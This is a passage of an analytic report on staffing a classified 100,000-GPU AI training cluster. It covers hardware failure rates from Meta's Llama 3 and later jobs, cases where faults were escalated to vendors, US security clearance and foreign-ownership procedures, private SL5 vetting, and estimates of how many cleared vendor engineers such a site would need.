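*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a Meta paper, is the standard source for figures on failures. Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of training on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, or about one unexpected interruption every three hours. Data Center Dynamics quotes the paper as saying "significant manual intervention was only required three times", with automation handling the rest.

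Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 interruptions reported in this paper, or 35%, but most places that repeat the percentage, including Data Center Dynamics, give it as 30.1%. The counts for all the causes add up to exactly 419, so the error is in the percentage. The paper's total for all GPU problems, 58.7%, has the same error and should be 64% based on the counts.

Salpekar and colleagues supply newer figures, from a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs.

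| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty GPU (computing part) | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) |
| Devices on the server's internal bus (PCIe) | No separate count | 122 (18.0%) |
| Software bug | 54 (12.9%) | 48 (7.1%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8.4%) | 36 (5.3%) |
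| NCCL timeout | 7 (1.7%) | 61 (9.0%) |
| Numerical fault | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%) |
| Solid-state drive | 3 (0.7%) | 30 (4.4%) |
| All causes, including those not shown | 419 | 678 |
| Interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 3.8 | 2.3 |

The 3.8 figure assumes eight GPUs per server. The rate per server fell by about 40%, and faulty GPUs went from the leading cause to the fourth. Meta attributes this to its work on specific failure modes and its readiness to isolate malfunctioning GPUs. This is encouraging for a classified programme because Meta, a customer, achieved much of the improvement by running its own cluster well.

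Other causes grew, and some are harder to deal with. An NCCL timeout means only that a communication step did not finish, so almost any underlying fault could have caused it. Many of the drive failures came from a firmware bug that locked drives in read-only mode. Meta's automation found and removed the affected servers, but fixing the bug requires new firmware, which normally has to come from the drive's maker.

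Numerical faults took the most human effort. One example is silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong result without raising an error. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Google estimated one event every week or two when training its Gemini models. Meta traced the 37 numerical interruptions in its later job to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case the only symptom was a sudden jump in 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion. Engineers used the position of those parameters to identify the server that held them.

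That search required access to the model's weights and to the plan for distributing the model across the cluster, and Meta's staff did it themselves. A classified laboratory would also want its own staff to do the search, since few outsiders would have a good reason to see the weights or the plan. Once the laboratory has found the server, the vendor can examine the chip without knowing what the model was.

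### Scaling up to 100,000 GPUs

If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, the Llama 3 figures can be scaled to a 100,000-GPU cluster:

- Unexpected interruptions: 419 ÷ 54 × (100,000 ÷ 16,384) ≈ 47 a day
- Cases needing significant manual work: 3 ÷ 54 × (100,000 ÷ 16,384) ≈ 0.34 a day, or one every three days

On these figures, automation would restart the job without a vendor engineer after nearly all of the 47 interruptions a day.

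The estimate for manual work is uncertain because it rests on only three events, on hardware that is now two generations old. Manual work also need not be vendor work, and Meta's own engineers may have handled all three cases. Data from the later job lead to a similar estimate by a different method. That job had 678 interruptions, which at 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day corresponds to about 74 days of training. Seven servers had numerical faults in that time. Scaled up in the same way, that would mean a long investigation every three or four days.

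The assumption that interruptions rise linearly with cluster size looks too optimistic. Scaling up the later job's rate gives 29 interruptions a day at 100,000 GPUs, but Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at that size, or 80 a day. (They call this an estimate in one place and production data in another.) *MCCL* cites a calculation that also suggests a higher rate. Even if each link between a network card and its switch lasted five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 such links would see its first failure in under half an hour.

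At 80 interruptions a day, with the same share needing manual work as in Llama 3, a hard case would come up about every 42 hours. The two rates come to roughly 120 and 210 hard cases a year. No operator appears to have published how many of these cases reach a product engineer, which is the figure most needed to support Premise 1, the claim that frontier clusters need their vendors' own engineers.

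After a job restarts, the broken machine still has to be fixed. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month on its AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If each of the 47 daily interruptions took one server out of use and repairs took two days, about 94 of the cluster's 12,500 servers would be waiting at any time, or under 1%. If security procedures stretched repairs to two weeks, the number would be about 660, or 5%. These figures overstate the loss, because many faults need only a reset. But they give a rough sense of how much capacity is lost when technicians' access is slow, and a programme could make up most of that loss by buying more servers.

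### Faults with no known remedy

Spare machines do not help when every machine has the same fault. A job moved to a new server will hit the same bug in the firmware, driver or compiler, and a network that fails only under full load will fail again after the restart. In these cases, the lack of a product engineer could stop a programme rather than slightly shrink its cluster.

Failures are most common on new hardware. *SIGMA* reports that Microsoft had 5.52 disruptions a day when it first ran a cluster of more than 1,600 accelerators that were new to the market. Per chip, that is roughly seven times Meta's rate for Llama 3, though Microsoft counted disruptions anywhere in the cluster and Meta counted interruptions to one job. Many of the faults had no documented type or clear error code, so experts had to read logs and compare machines by hand. The team also found numerical errors in the software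 for the new chips, including one in a standard attention routine that took four days to diagnose.

In March 2025 the new cluster's software recovered from 43% of hardware failures without human help, and by July it recovered from 98%. Each time engineers identified a new fault, the system stored its signature so that it could detect the fault again. Meta similarly found that two ordinary hardware faults, missing GPUs and bad network cables, were most frequent early in a server's life. A classified programme could therefore avoid many unknown faults by running new hardware on non-sensitive jobs for several months, if its schedule allowed the delay.

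Meta, however, has often been the first to encounter a problem. ZenML's *Scaling LLM Infrastructure* summarises a talk by three Meta engineers about the company's 24,000-GPU clusters. Common failures included GPUs falling off the bus, drivers hanging and memory errors that the hardware could not correct. Many of these problems required work with vendors who had never seen such failure patterns. The summary doesn't identify which patterns were new or what the vendors contributed, and it doesn't show that their engineers worked in Meta's server rooms. Still, the vendors had no ready answer, so Meta, like Oracle in Batam, needed people who could work out something new about the product.

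The same talk described a fault that Meta's staff fixed without a vendor. One evening the speed of a training job fell by half. The staff found that a single GPU was overheating and had slowed itself down, which held up the rest of the job. They removed the server containing it, and the speed recovered.

Some faults appear only on clusters larger than any vendor's test bench. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025), a summary of a later Meta talk, describes a job on 8,000 GPUs in several data centres, one of which ran 30% slow. Engineers could not reproduce the slowdown with fewer GPUs, and the usual measurements showed nothing wrong. New firmware on the network cards had different settings from the rest of the fleet, and correcting the settings recovered about 10%. A monitoring tool competing for processor time caused the rest of the slowdown.

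This is good evidence for Premise 2, on direct contact with the running machine, because nobody could have sent the vendor a small test case, so whoever solved the problem had to work on the full cluster. It is weaker evidence for needing the vendor, since by this account Meta's network engineers solved the problem, and both causes were things a customer could change. A laboratory with a less experienced network team might have had to ask for help.

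Lablup's cluster had a comparable problem, and there the vendors clearly took part. Loading data at the start of a job should have taken minutes, but it took more than eight hours on 60 nodes. Tests on two to four nodes had shown nothing unusual. Five companies ran the cluster: SK Telecom operated the cloud, Upstage built the model, Lablup managed the jobs, NVIDIA supplied the hardware, and VAST Data supplied the storage. Each company could see its own layer, but no single layer explained the delay.

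Upstage and VAST Data found the cause by putting all their measurements on one timeline. The training program was meant to read large files from start to finish, but the storage system received many small, scattered requests, and the part of it that keeps track of files could not keep up. Upstage split the files differently, VAST Data changed how the storage deleted files and read ahead, and the loading time fell to under eight minutes. The vendors needed shared data, and there is no sign that they needed physical access to the racks. But sharing that data would also be awkward at a classified site, because measurements from the application and the storage together show how a laboratory feeds data to its model.

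Even a chip's maker can struggle when someone else controls the machine around it. NVIDIA runs large fleets of its own GPUs on rented cloud servers, and two of its engineers spoke about this in March 2026 at SREcon, a conference for people who keep large computer systems running. In the abstract for *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Hoffman and Smith (2026) warn that supposedly uniform capacity hides differences in hardware and "invisible" states in the layers below. They add that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a failure every day. The rate per GPU in Meta's Llama 3 job was almost five times as high. The abstract gives no counts by cause, so it doesn't show how often NVIDIA's operators turn to the company's chip designers. It does suggest that engineers who know the product also need to see into the host, which a classified site might not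 allow.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* is the best public account of a laboratory taking a fault to a product's designers. It describes three bugs that made Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. The bugs arose while Claude was answering users rather than in training, but Anthropic's response would apply to either. One bug was in the compiler that translates programs for Google's TPU chips. Claude's software chose each next word from the most probable candidates, which the chip found using a fast approximate method. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, that method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

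Anthropic had unknowingly hidden the bug since December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem, and exposed it by removing the workaround in August. The symptoms then varied with the operations that ran before or after, and with whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the error and sent it to the Google engineers who had developed the method. Without waiting for the repaired compiler, Anthropic withdrew the change and switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

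Fixing this fault required product engineers, but they had no reason to visit. They could work from a short program that returns the right answer on an ordinary processor and the wrong one on a TPU. Such a program contains no model weights, and a security officer could review it before it left the building. Google's engineers could work on the compiler while Claude kept running.

The hard part was getting to the short program. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers may look at users' conversations, and the company found that these limits kept them from examining the ones they needed to identify the bugs. Classification would put similar limits on a laboratory's own staff, who would have to isolate each fault before anyone at the vendor could start work on it.

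## What it takes to clear a vendor and its engineers

If a laboratory cannot reproduce a fault with a short program, someone from the vendor may have to see the machine. At a classified site, the government must first clear that person's employer and then the person, and whoever controls the programme must agree to let them in. Most of the procedure is in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the federal rulebook for contractors that handle classified information.

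The manual defines access as the ability and opportunity to learn classified information. The definition covers even work that requires no classified knowledge, if reasonable physical barriers cannot stop the worker from seeing or hearing classified information. A technician who replaces a cable next to a screen showing a secret training job could therefore come under these rules.

### Clearing the company

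A vendor cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the work has to require access to classified information. A cleared AI laboratory could sponsor its chip supplier. But a prime contractor's clearance must be at least as high as its subcontractors', so a laboratory with only a Secret clearance could not bring in a vendor at Top Secret. The laboratory also cannot request clearances for the vendor's employees, so the vendor needs its own facility clearance.

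To qualify, the vendor must be organised under American law and located in the United States, which rules out its overseas offices. It also needs a record of lawful business conduct and cleared people in three posts: the senior manager responsible for the company, a facility security officer, and an official in charge of detecting insider threats. The government assesses a subsidiary separately from its parent, so a multinational could put its classified work in an American subsidiary. If the government decides the parent needs a clearance too, its clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's.

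The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees an estimated 90% to 95% of the government's classified contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. DCSA has rejected many applications because of problems with the paperwork. In 2023 it was rejecting 53% of sponsorship packages and 70% of packages for new or upgraded facility clearances. Companies needed an average of 2.5 rounds to get a new or upgraded clearance. By March 2026 the agency had drafted a handbook to reduce these rejections, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), the committee in which government and industry discuss the programme.

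The managers' clearances take longer than the paperwork. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers, puts the deadline for their investigation requests and fingerprints at day 45. A Top Secret clearance currently takes 243 days on average, so a company whose managers start with no clearances might wait about nine months for those clearances. If its engineers applied only then, they would be cleared about 17 months after the process began.

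The two waits can overlap. If employees need classified information to negotiate a contract or prepare a bid, the company may put them forward for clearance while its own is being processed. They still get no access until both clearances are complete. DCSA can also grant an interim facility clearance at its discretion. For a single narrowly defined contract, it can grant a limited facility clearance if the contracting agency shows a compelling need and accepts the risk. A government that badly wanted a particular vendor could move faster than these averages.

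### The foreign ownership review

The government must also decide whether the vendor is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which means that a foreign interest has the power to direct the company in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The company declares its foreign ties on a standard form, the SF 328. If the government finds FOCI, the company is ineligible until it has measures in place to deal with it. The usual measures for a foreign owner depend on how much control it has.

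| Foreign owner's position | Usual arrangement | What it involves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owns shares but has no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board certifies each year that the owner is kept away from classified information |
| Has a right to board seats but not control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director, with no limits on the company's access |
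| Controls the company and keeps a minority voice on the board | Special security agreement | Access to Top Secret and other especially protected information generally requires a finding that it serves the national interest |
| Controls the company but gives up its votes | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens vote the shares, with no limits on the company's access |

For a large American chip maker, trade is likely to be harder to deal with than ownership. Question 11 on the form covers any agreements with foreign persons, and a chip maker that buys from and sells to much of the world would have many to list. An industry representative told NISPPAC that answering the question takes months of coordination inside a company, because it includes commercial arrangements that have nothing to do with security. Companies then have 30 days to report significant changes.

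When the concern is something other than foreign ownership, the government can ask a company to reduce its foreign income or to separate the part that does classified work. A chip maker is unlikely to give up its foreign customers, so separation seems more realistic. But the product engineers who design chips for all customers would normally stay in the commercial part, so the classified part would have to get their help without telling them what it was working on.

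### Clearance without classified rooms

A vendor can hold a facility clearance without storing anything classified. The government calls such companies "non-possessing" or "access elsewhere", because their cleared staff see classified material only at government sites or at other cleared contractors. A chip maker could therefore send cleared engineers to a laboratory's cluster while keeping its own offices entirely commercial.

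Many cleared facilities hold no classified material. GAO reports more than 12,500 cleared facilities in total, and one DCSA centre oversees about 5,000 that hold none, or 40% of the programme. Agency officials put the total number of these "access-elsewhere" facilities at about 8,000. Their companies don't have to build and accredit secure rooms, which industry representatives say takes 12 to 18 months. They also have security reviews less often, with a baseline of every 18 months, compared with every 12 for facilities that hold classified material.

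However, the vendor still needs a sponsor, cleared managers, a FOCI review and a clearance for every engineer it sends. If it needs a formal FOCI arrangement, it also loses part of the benefit, because its reviews go back to every 12 months and DCSA's centre for access-elsewhere companies does not handle it. That centre had 11 government staff and 47 contractors in June 2025. DCSA employees in all 12 of GAO's focus groups reported problems such as too few staff.

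Escalating faults to the vendor's other engineers is a bigger problem. A cleared engineer who finds a strange fault at the site can't take a classified log back to an office with no classified storage, or show it to uncleared colleagues. A designer who needs to see the log has to be cleared and travel to the site. A pilot programme lets small defence contractors and universities do classified work on another company's systems instead of building their own, but a large chip maker would not qualify as a small business.

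### Clearing the engineer

Once the vendor is eligible, it has to determine that an engineer needs classified information to carry out a classified contract. The manual tells companies to request as few clearances as efficient operation allows, and forbids them to build up a "cache" of cleared employees. This is awkward when faults are unpredictable, because the vendor is not allowed to clear a whole driver team just in case. A contract that explicitly required several specialists to be on call might justify more requests, but the requirement would have to be in the contract before the faults appeared.

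The engineer must normally be a US citizen and prove it with a document such as a passport or birth certificate. The manual's exception for contractors' foreign employees is the limited access authorisation. DCSA may grant one when a foreign national has unique or unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve it. The authorisation does not cover Top Secret or intelligence information, or anything the government has not approved for release to the person's own country.

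The manual also leaves agencies free to grant individuals access outside the contractor programme, under the executive orders that govern such decisions. A government that wanted to bring in a few chip designers might use that power, but it would be a poor way to staff routine support.

An ordinary applicant fills in the SF-86, a long background questionnaire, and gives fingerprints. Investigators check the answers against records and may interview people. Officials then adjudicate the case, weighing the results against national guidelines to decide whether the person is eligible. The engineer signs a non-disclosure agreement before seeing anything classified.

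ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, reports DCSA's latest average times for new industry applicants, in days:

| Phase | Secret | Top Secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initiation | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

More than half of the wait comes after the investigators have finished. In March 2026, DCSA officials said that clearing a backlog of investigations had sent many more cases to the adjudicators, who then had a backlog of about 12,000. They were trying to close straightforward cases quickly. The delay therefore reflects staffing and priorities as well as the time needed to check a person's history, and the government could presumably process a favoured programme's applicants first.

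Older clearance times look shorter partly because DCSA counted only the fastest 90% of cases, whereas it now averages all of them. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) uses the older method for its industry times of 156 days for Secret and 227 days for Top Secret in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. The process may therefore not have slowed as much as the rise in reported times suggests.

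Government-wide averages are lower still. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 92 days for Secret and 205 for Top Secret in the same quarter, again for the fastest 90%. As ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains, these averages include very many military recruits, so they are a poor guide for a chip company. The official data may also be unreliable. A job-board article, *What DCSA Actually Does*, cites a December 2025 GAO review that found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate, with a third of it off by more than 20%. A 20% error in the current Top Secret figure would be about seven weeks.

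Delay is more common than refusal. The head of the office that hears industrial clearance cases told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. But this rate covers only people whose employers chose to put them forward, and a vendor's firmware team may include more people with foreign ties than a typical defence contractor does.

An interim clearance can shorten the wait. DCSA may grant one at Secret or Top Secret if it finds no adverse evidence about the applicant. The clearance normally lasts no more than a year. An engineer with an interim Top Secret clearance may see Top Secret information, though each of the most restricted programmes decides whether to accept it. DCSA can withdraw the clearance if problems emerge, and the engineer can't appeal. An interim clearance might be all an engineer needs for a three-month bring-up.

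Engineers who already have clearances can get through the process much faster. The Performance Accountability Council reports that within the Department of Defense, accepting a person whom the government has already vetted at the same level or higher takes about two days. Hiring cleared people and teaching them the product could work for technicians, but someone trained this way can't quickly replace an engineer who spent years designing a network card.

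### Access to the programme

An engineer with a clearance and a need-to-know may still need further approval. Access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which SCIFs are built to protect, requires a separate decision by the authority that controls it. So does joining a special access programme, which limits who may know about the work more tightly than its classification alone would.

These decisions add time that the published averages leave out. In March 2026, industry representatives complained to NISPPAC that the military departments had made no progress in over a year on fixing the inefficient process for nominating contractors for SCI. The problem seems fixable, since an Air Force pilot cut processing times by 60% to 80%. A Defense Department official said the pilot was recovering about $100 million a year in lost billable work, which suggests that many cleared people had been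 waiting.

Some agencies also require a polygraph, a test that records bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. Under the manual, agencies whose policies authorise polygraphs may use them when necessary to decide eligibility. If relevant information emerges, the investigation can expand. Clearance times would therefore be less predictable at a laboratory under an agency that uses polygraphs than at one under an agency that does not, even if both worked at Top Secret.

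The Department of Energy has its own clearances, called L and Q, which would matter if the government followed Nevo's proposal to model secure AI data centres on the department's national laboratories. L requires the same tier of investigation as Secret, and Q the same tier as Top Secret. The department's order, *Personnel Security* (2022), covers access to special nuclear material as well as classified information, and it also requires a need-to-know.

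An engineer with a current Top Secret clearance should not normally have to repeat the investigation to get a Q clearance, because agencies are supposed to accept each other's investigations. Access to Restricted Data, which is information about nuclear weapons and materials, requires a further decision, and an interim Secret clearance is not enough. AI training would not involve Restricted Data just because the Department of Energy owned the building, but officials at a national laboratory that also did weapons work might still want vendors to have Q clearances.

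### The private route in the draft SL5 standard

A laboratory that followed the draft SL5 standard but did no classified work could skip the government's clearance procedure. Thiergart and colleagues give every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custody of the most protected model weights. The laboratory does the vetting, so a vendor's engineer needs no government sponsor and the vendor needs no facility clearance.

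Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's questionnaire, and the laboratory relies on private sources it may lawfully use. Applicants for SenL-4 and SenL-5 are also interviewed, as are their references. The laboratory repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and monitors people more closely at higher levels. The government has largely dropped such fixed intervals. According to ExecutiveGov, DCSA ended requests for periodic reinvestigations in June 2026 and relies instead on continuous vetting, in which automated record checks flag new problems.

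Restrictions on the engineer also grow with each level. SenL-3 requires reporting foreign contacts and limits second jobs, SenL-4 adds notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions after the engineer leaves the job. An engineer who serves many of a vendor's customers might reasonably refuse to let one customer limit where they can work next. The draft's personnel controls also have no rule for one laboratory to accept another's vetting, whereas government clearances generally carry over between agencies. A firmware designer needed by several laboratories could therefore face several rounds of interviews.

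Thiergart and colleagues do not say how long private vetting takes, but it would have to be fairly quick to fit their six-month target for activating SL5. A Secret clearance takes six and a half months on average and a Top Secret clearance eight, so if a laboratory relied on government clearances instead, engineers would on average miss the target even if they applied on the day of the decision.

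The draft's first open question is whether private vetting is enough. It calls its scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of a clearance. Besides classified contracts, it suggests information sharing with the government or new legal powers as ways to strengthen the scheme. The doubt is well founded, because a company cannot search intelligence files for signs that an applicant works for a foreign service, and SL5 is meant to keep such people out. The draft partly makes up for this by requiring two authorised people to be present in protected rooms and two to approve critical operations on model weights.

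### Three hard cases

Suppose the engineer who wrote a network card's firmware is a British citizen and a permanent resident of the United States. The engineer may well have what the manual counts as unique skills. But the vendor probably also employs an American who knows some of the code, so officials could argue that a clearable citizen is readily available. If the information on the cluster is Top Secret, a limited access authorisation cannot cover it, whatever the engineer's skills. If it is Secret, the government would have to approve its release to Britain. It would be far less likely to approve release to China if the engineer were a Chinese citizen.

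The author cannot get an interim clearance in any of these cases, because only citizens are eligible. The vendor would have to train a citizen or have the author help from outside the programme. A laboratory using private vetting would have more freedom, but the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists equivalent screening for non-US citizens as unresolved.

A dual national is in a much better position. The citizenship rule requires only proof of US citizenship, so an engineer with American and Israeli passports can apply for both a full clearance and an interim one. Under the government's adjudication guidelines, a second citizenship is not disqualifying by itself, but officials must consider foreign family, property and loyalties. Concealing any of these would count heavily against the engineer. Checking relatives and finances abroad may also take longer than average, so a vendor with an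 urgent fault would be unwise to count on the case finishing in 243 days. The 98% approval rate covers all applicants, so it is a poor guide to dual nationals' chances.

An engineer with a final Top Secret clearance can still be refused access. The programme's authority may decide that the task does not justify access, or may limit the number of people it admits. Ordinary appeal rights are of little help, because the Department of Defense directive on reviewing industrial clearance decisions does not apply to SCI or special access programmes. A minor record can also hold an engineer up. Industry representatives told DCSA that an unresolved continuous-vetting alert can stop a cleared worker from moving to a new contract or special access programme, with no reliable date for a decision.

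A vendor could therefore employ dozens of cleared engineers but have none that a particular programme would admit in a given week. The site would then have to treat even an engineer with a Top Secret clearance as a visitor.

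## How many cleared engineers vendors could field

Premise 4 of the argument is that vendors cannot clear enough of the right people. On the assumptions below, a classified cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs only about 75 cleared people from its vendors and their contractors, and NVIDIA alone has about 42,000 employees. Finding the right people is harder, because many of the engineers who design NVIDIA's networks work in Israel and some of its US-based staff are on visas.

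Nobody outside the vendors can look up how many of their staff hold clearances. Listed companies report how many people they employ, but NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Arista, HPE, Dell and Supermicro don't have to disclose how many are cleared. NVIDIA's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026 lists 31,000 people in research and development and 11,000 in other roles, but gives no figure for clearances. Both supply and demand therefore have to be estimated.

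### How many people a site needs

The usual way to size a round-the-clock team is to count posts, meaning jobs that somebody must be doing at any given hour:

people = posts × 168 ÷ productive hours per week

Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week. An employee on a 40-hour week who is away for about five weeks a year, for holidays, illness and training, averages about 36 productive hours a week, so the post needs 168 ÷ 36, or about 4.7 people. The figure falls to 4.2 at 40 productive hours and rises to 5.6 at 30. Covering the post for only nine hours each weekday reduces the requirement much more, to 45 ÷ 36, or 1.25 people.

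The number of field technician posts depends on how often hardware breaks. Meta's failure figures, scaled to 100,000 GPUs, gave between 47 and 80 interruptions a day. Each one might occupy a technician for an hour and a half, though this is a guess, since many faults need only a reset and others need a new part and a long retest. At that rate, 80 interruptions a day would make 120 hours of work, enough to fill five posts, which would take 24 people. At 47 interruptions a day, three posts and 14 people would be enough.

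Vendors have fewer customer-facing engineers. A site that wants one engineer who knows the servers and GPUs and another who knows the network, both available at any hour, needs 10 people, or three if it can wait until morning for help.

The formula does not work for product engineers, because the number needed depends on the range of specialities more than on the hours of work. The earlier estimate for a 100,000-GPU cluster was 120 to 210 hard cases a year. If one in ten needed a designer for a week, the total would be 12 to 21 weeks of work, less than half of one person's year. But no single person could do it all, since different people wrote the GPU's driver and the network card's firmware. Suppose the hardware and its software divide into 20 specialities and the programme wants two cleared people in each, in case one is away. It then needs 40 cleared product engineers, each of whom would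 spend at most about half a week a year on the cluster's faults. A vendor has little reason to put 40 designers through an eight-month process for so little work, and the government's rule against a "cache" of cleared employees also discourages it.

| Cleared people needed | Low, one site | Middle, one site | High, one site | Middle, five sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field technicians | 13 | 24 | 56 | 120 |
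| Customer-facing engineers | 3 | 10 | 23 | 50 |
| Product engineers | 20 | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Total | 36 | 74 | 199 | 210 |

The low case assumes three technician posts, customer-facing engineers on weekdays only, 40 productive hours, and ten specialities with two people each. The high case assumes that technicians always work in pairs, which makes ten posts, and that the site wants four customer-facing engineers on duty at all times. It also assumes 30 productive hours and 40 specialities with three people each.

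The number of technicians and customer-facing engineers grows in proportion to the number of sites, because each site needs its own shifts. Product engineers can travel, so the same 40 could serve five sites as long as the sites did not all need the same person at once. Such conflicts would be most likely when several sites started up the same new hardware in the same months. On the high assumptions, five sites need 515 people. Reasonable changes to the assumptions give totals from dozens to hundreds, and only quite strange ones bring the total into the thousands.

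People also leave, and their replacements need clearances. NVIDIA reports that 3.7% of its staff left in fiscal 2026, compared with an average of 21.9% for the technology industry. At the industry rate, a team of 24 technicians loses about five people a year. If each replacement waits eight months for a Top Secret clearance, three or four positions are empty at any time, so the site would have to keep that many spare technicians or hire people who already hold clearances. At NVIDIA's rate, a team of ten loses someone every two or three years.

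### What the national laboratories asked for

The American nuclear weapons laboratories already run large classified machines, so their contracts are the best available check on these numbers. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5 System* (2024) describes what the laboratory wanted from the vendor of its next supercomputer. HPE is building ATS-5, now called Mission, around NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. It will run only classified work, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post.

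Los Alamos asked for a price for four on-site analysts for four years each, two for system software and two for applications. All four needed the Department of Energy's Q clearance. The analysts were an option, so the laboratory could buy none of them.

Los Alamos also wanted prices for two kinds of maintenance. Under one, the vendor covers the machine day and night and has someone on site within four hours of a hardware fault. Under the other, the vendor works nine hours each weekday and trains the laboratory's staff to make repairs at other times. Either way, the vendor must obtain the clearances its on-site support staff need. Los Alamos did not fix the number of maintenance staff. If HPE chose to keep one person on duty at all hours, it would need five people, or nine including the analysts.

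Mission is small compared with a frontier cluster. Los Alamos capped its power at 20 megawatts, including storage. A cluster of 100,000 Vera Rubin GPUs would fill about 1,390 racks and, at 200 kilowatts per rack, draw about 280 megawatts, or 14 times Mission's limit. Mission replaces Crossroads, which has 6,144 nodes with Intel CPUs and no GPUs. NVIDIA describes Mission's planned configuration as GPU nodes plus 2,300 standalone CPUs.

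If the need for analysts grew in proportion to power, that cluster would need 56. If it depended on the variety of faults, four might still be enough, because 1,390 identical racks mostly fail in the same ways. The middle estimate of ten customer-facing engineers lies between these. Los Alamos probably needs less tuning help for its size than a frontier laboratory, because it expects simulation codes that run on its current machines to run well on the new one, while a frontier laboratory keeps changing its training software.

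The laboratories have asked for less on their more ordinary clusters. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Request for Proposals B640169* (2020) covered clusters for Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the largest of which could have nearly 3,900 nodes (24 units of about 162 each). When a bidder asked what clearances its repair staff would need, Livermore answered that they would need only the standard badge for uncleared people, and that it did not expect them to need L or Q badges at any of the three laboratories. The answer did not distinguish clusters for classified work from the rest, so it may not apply to the most restricted rooms.

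Both documents are requests for bids, so they show what the laboratories wanted, not which staff the vendors eventually sent. Still, Los Alamos asked bidders to price only four cleared analysts for a large classified machine planned on the newest NVIDIA hardware. A frontier laboratory that moved into a classified building would lack the weapons laboratories' long experience of running such machines, so it might rely on its vendors more at first.

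### Where the product engineers are

NVIDIA got most of its networking business by buying Mellanox, an Israeli company, in 2020. NVIDIA now has more than 6,000 employees in Israel, three times as many as when it bought Mellanox, according to Globes' *Nvidia inaugurates expanded Beersheva R&D center*. They work in five research and development centres, and most are in Yokneam, as CTech reports.

These teams help develop NVIDIA's current and upcoming products as well as supporting older ones. JNS reports that staff at the Beersheva centre help to develop both of NVIDIA's network switch families (Spectrum-X and Quantum-X), its ConnectX network cards, its BlueField data processors and NVLink. These products cover the links within a rack and most of the network between racks. CTech reported after one of the company's developer conferences that the Yokneam centre would lead three of NVIDIA's four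 biggest upcoming developments. NVIDIA is also planning a campus for more than 10,000 people in Kiryat Tivon, near Haifa, according to Ynetnews' *Nvidia doubles down on its 'second home' Israel*, so the dependence on its engineers in Israel is likely to grow.

Gray failures, NCCL timeouts and links that slow down under load often turn out to be network faults, and a site that keeps escalating one could easily need an NVIDIA engineer in Yokneam, Israel. An Israeli citizen there could not get an American clearance in the ordinary way, and a dual citizen of Israel and the United States would have to do the classified work through the American company. NVIDIA also has network engineers in the United States, but only NVIDIA knows how many of them could replace the author of a particular piece of firmware.

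Los Alamos has accepted this dependence. Mission will use switches from Quantum-X800, a product family the Israeli teams work on. The laboratory evidently believes it can run a classified machine even though many of the network's designers could not get a Q clearance. It has not had to prove this yet, since Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) expected the first two Vera Rubin racks late in 2026 and full deployment of Mission and a sister machine, Vision, in 2027 and 2028.

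### How many of the others are citizens

NVIDIA does not report its employees' citizenship, but visa records allow a rough estimate of one group of non-citizens, those on the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled foreign workers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Jensen Huang shrugs off Trump's $100K visa fee*, estimated that a new fee of $100,000 per visa would have cost NVIDIA $147.3 million for the visas approved in 2025, which implies about 1,473 approvals. An approval normally lasts up to three years. If NVIDIA got that many every year and each worker needed one approval every three years, it would have about 4,400 H-1B employees at once.

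The true number could be lower, since approvals include changes to existing visas and NVIDIA used to hire fewer people. It is also rising. NDTV reports that the company had about 1,200 certified H-1B positions in the first half of fiscal 2026, up from about 1,000 a year earlier. Certification is an early step, so not every certified position leads to a new worker. These figures exclude permanent residents, who also cannot get ordinary clearances.

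Subtracting 6,000 people in Israel and 4,400 visa holders from NVIDIA's 42,000 employees leaves about 31,600. On these numbers, that is the most NVIDIA could put forward for clearances, ignoring the few Americans in Israel. The true figure is much lower, because 31,600 still includes permanent residents and everyone in 36 other countries. But even a tenth of it would be more than 3,000 people, many times the 74 that one site needs.

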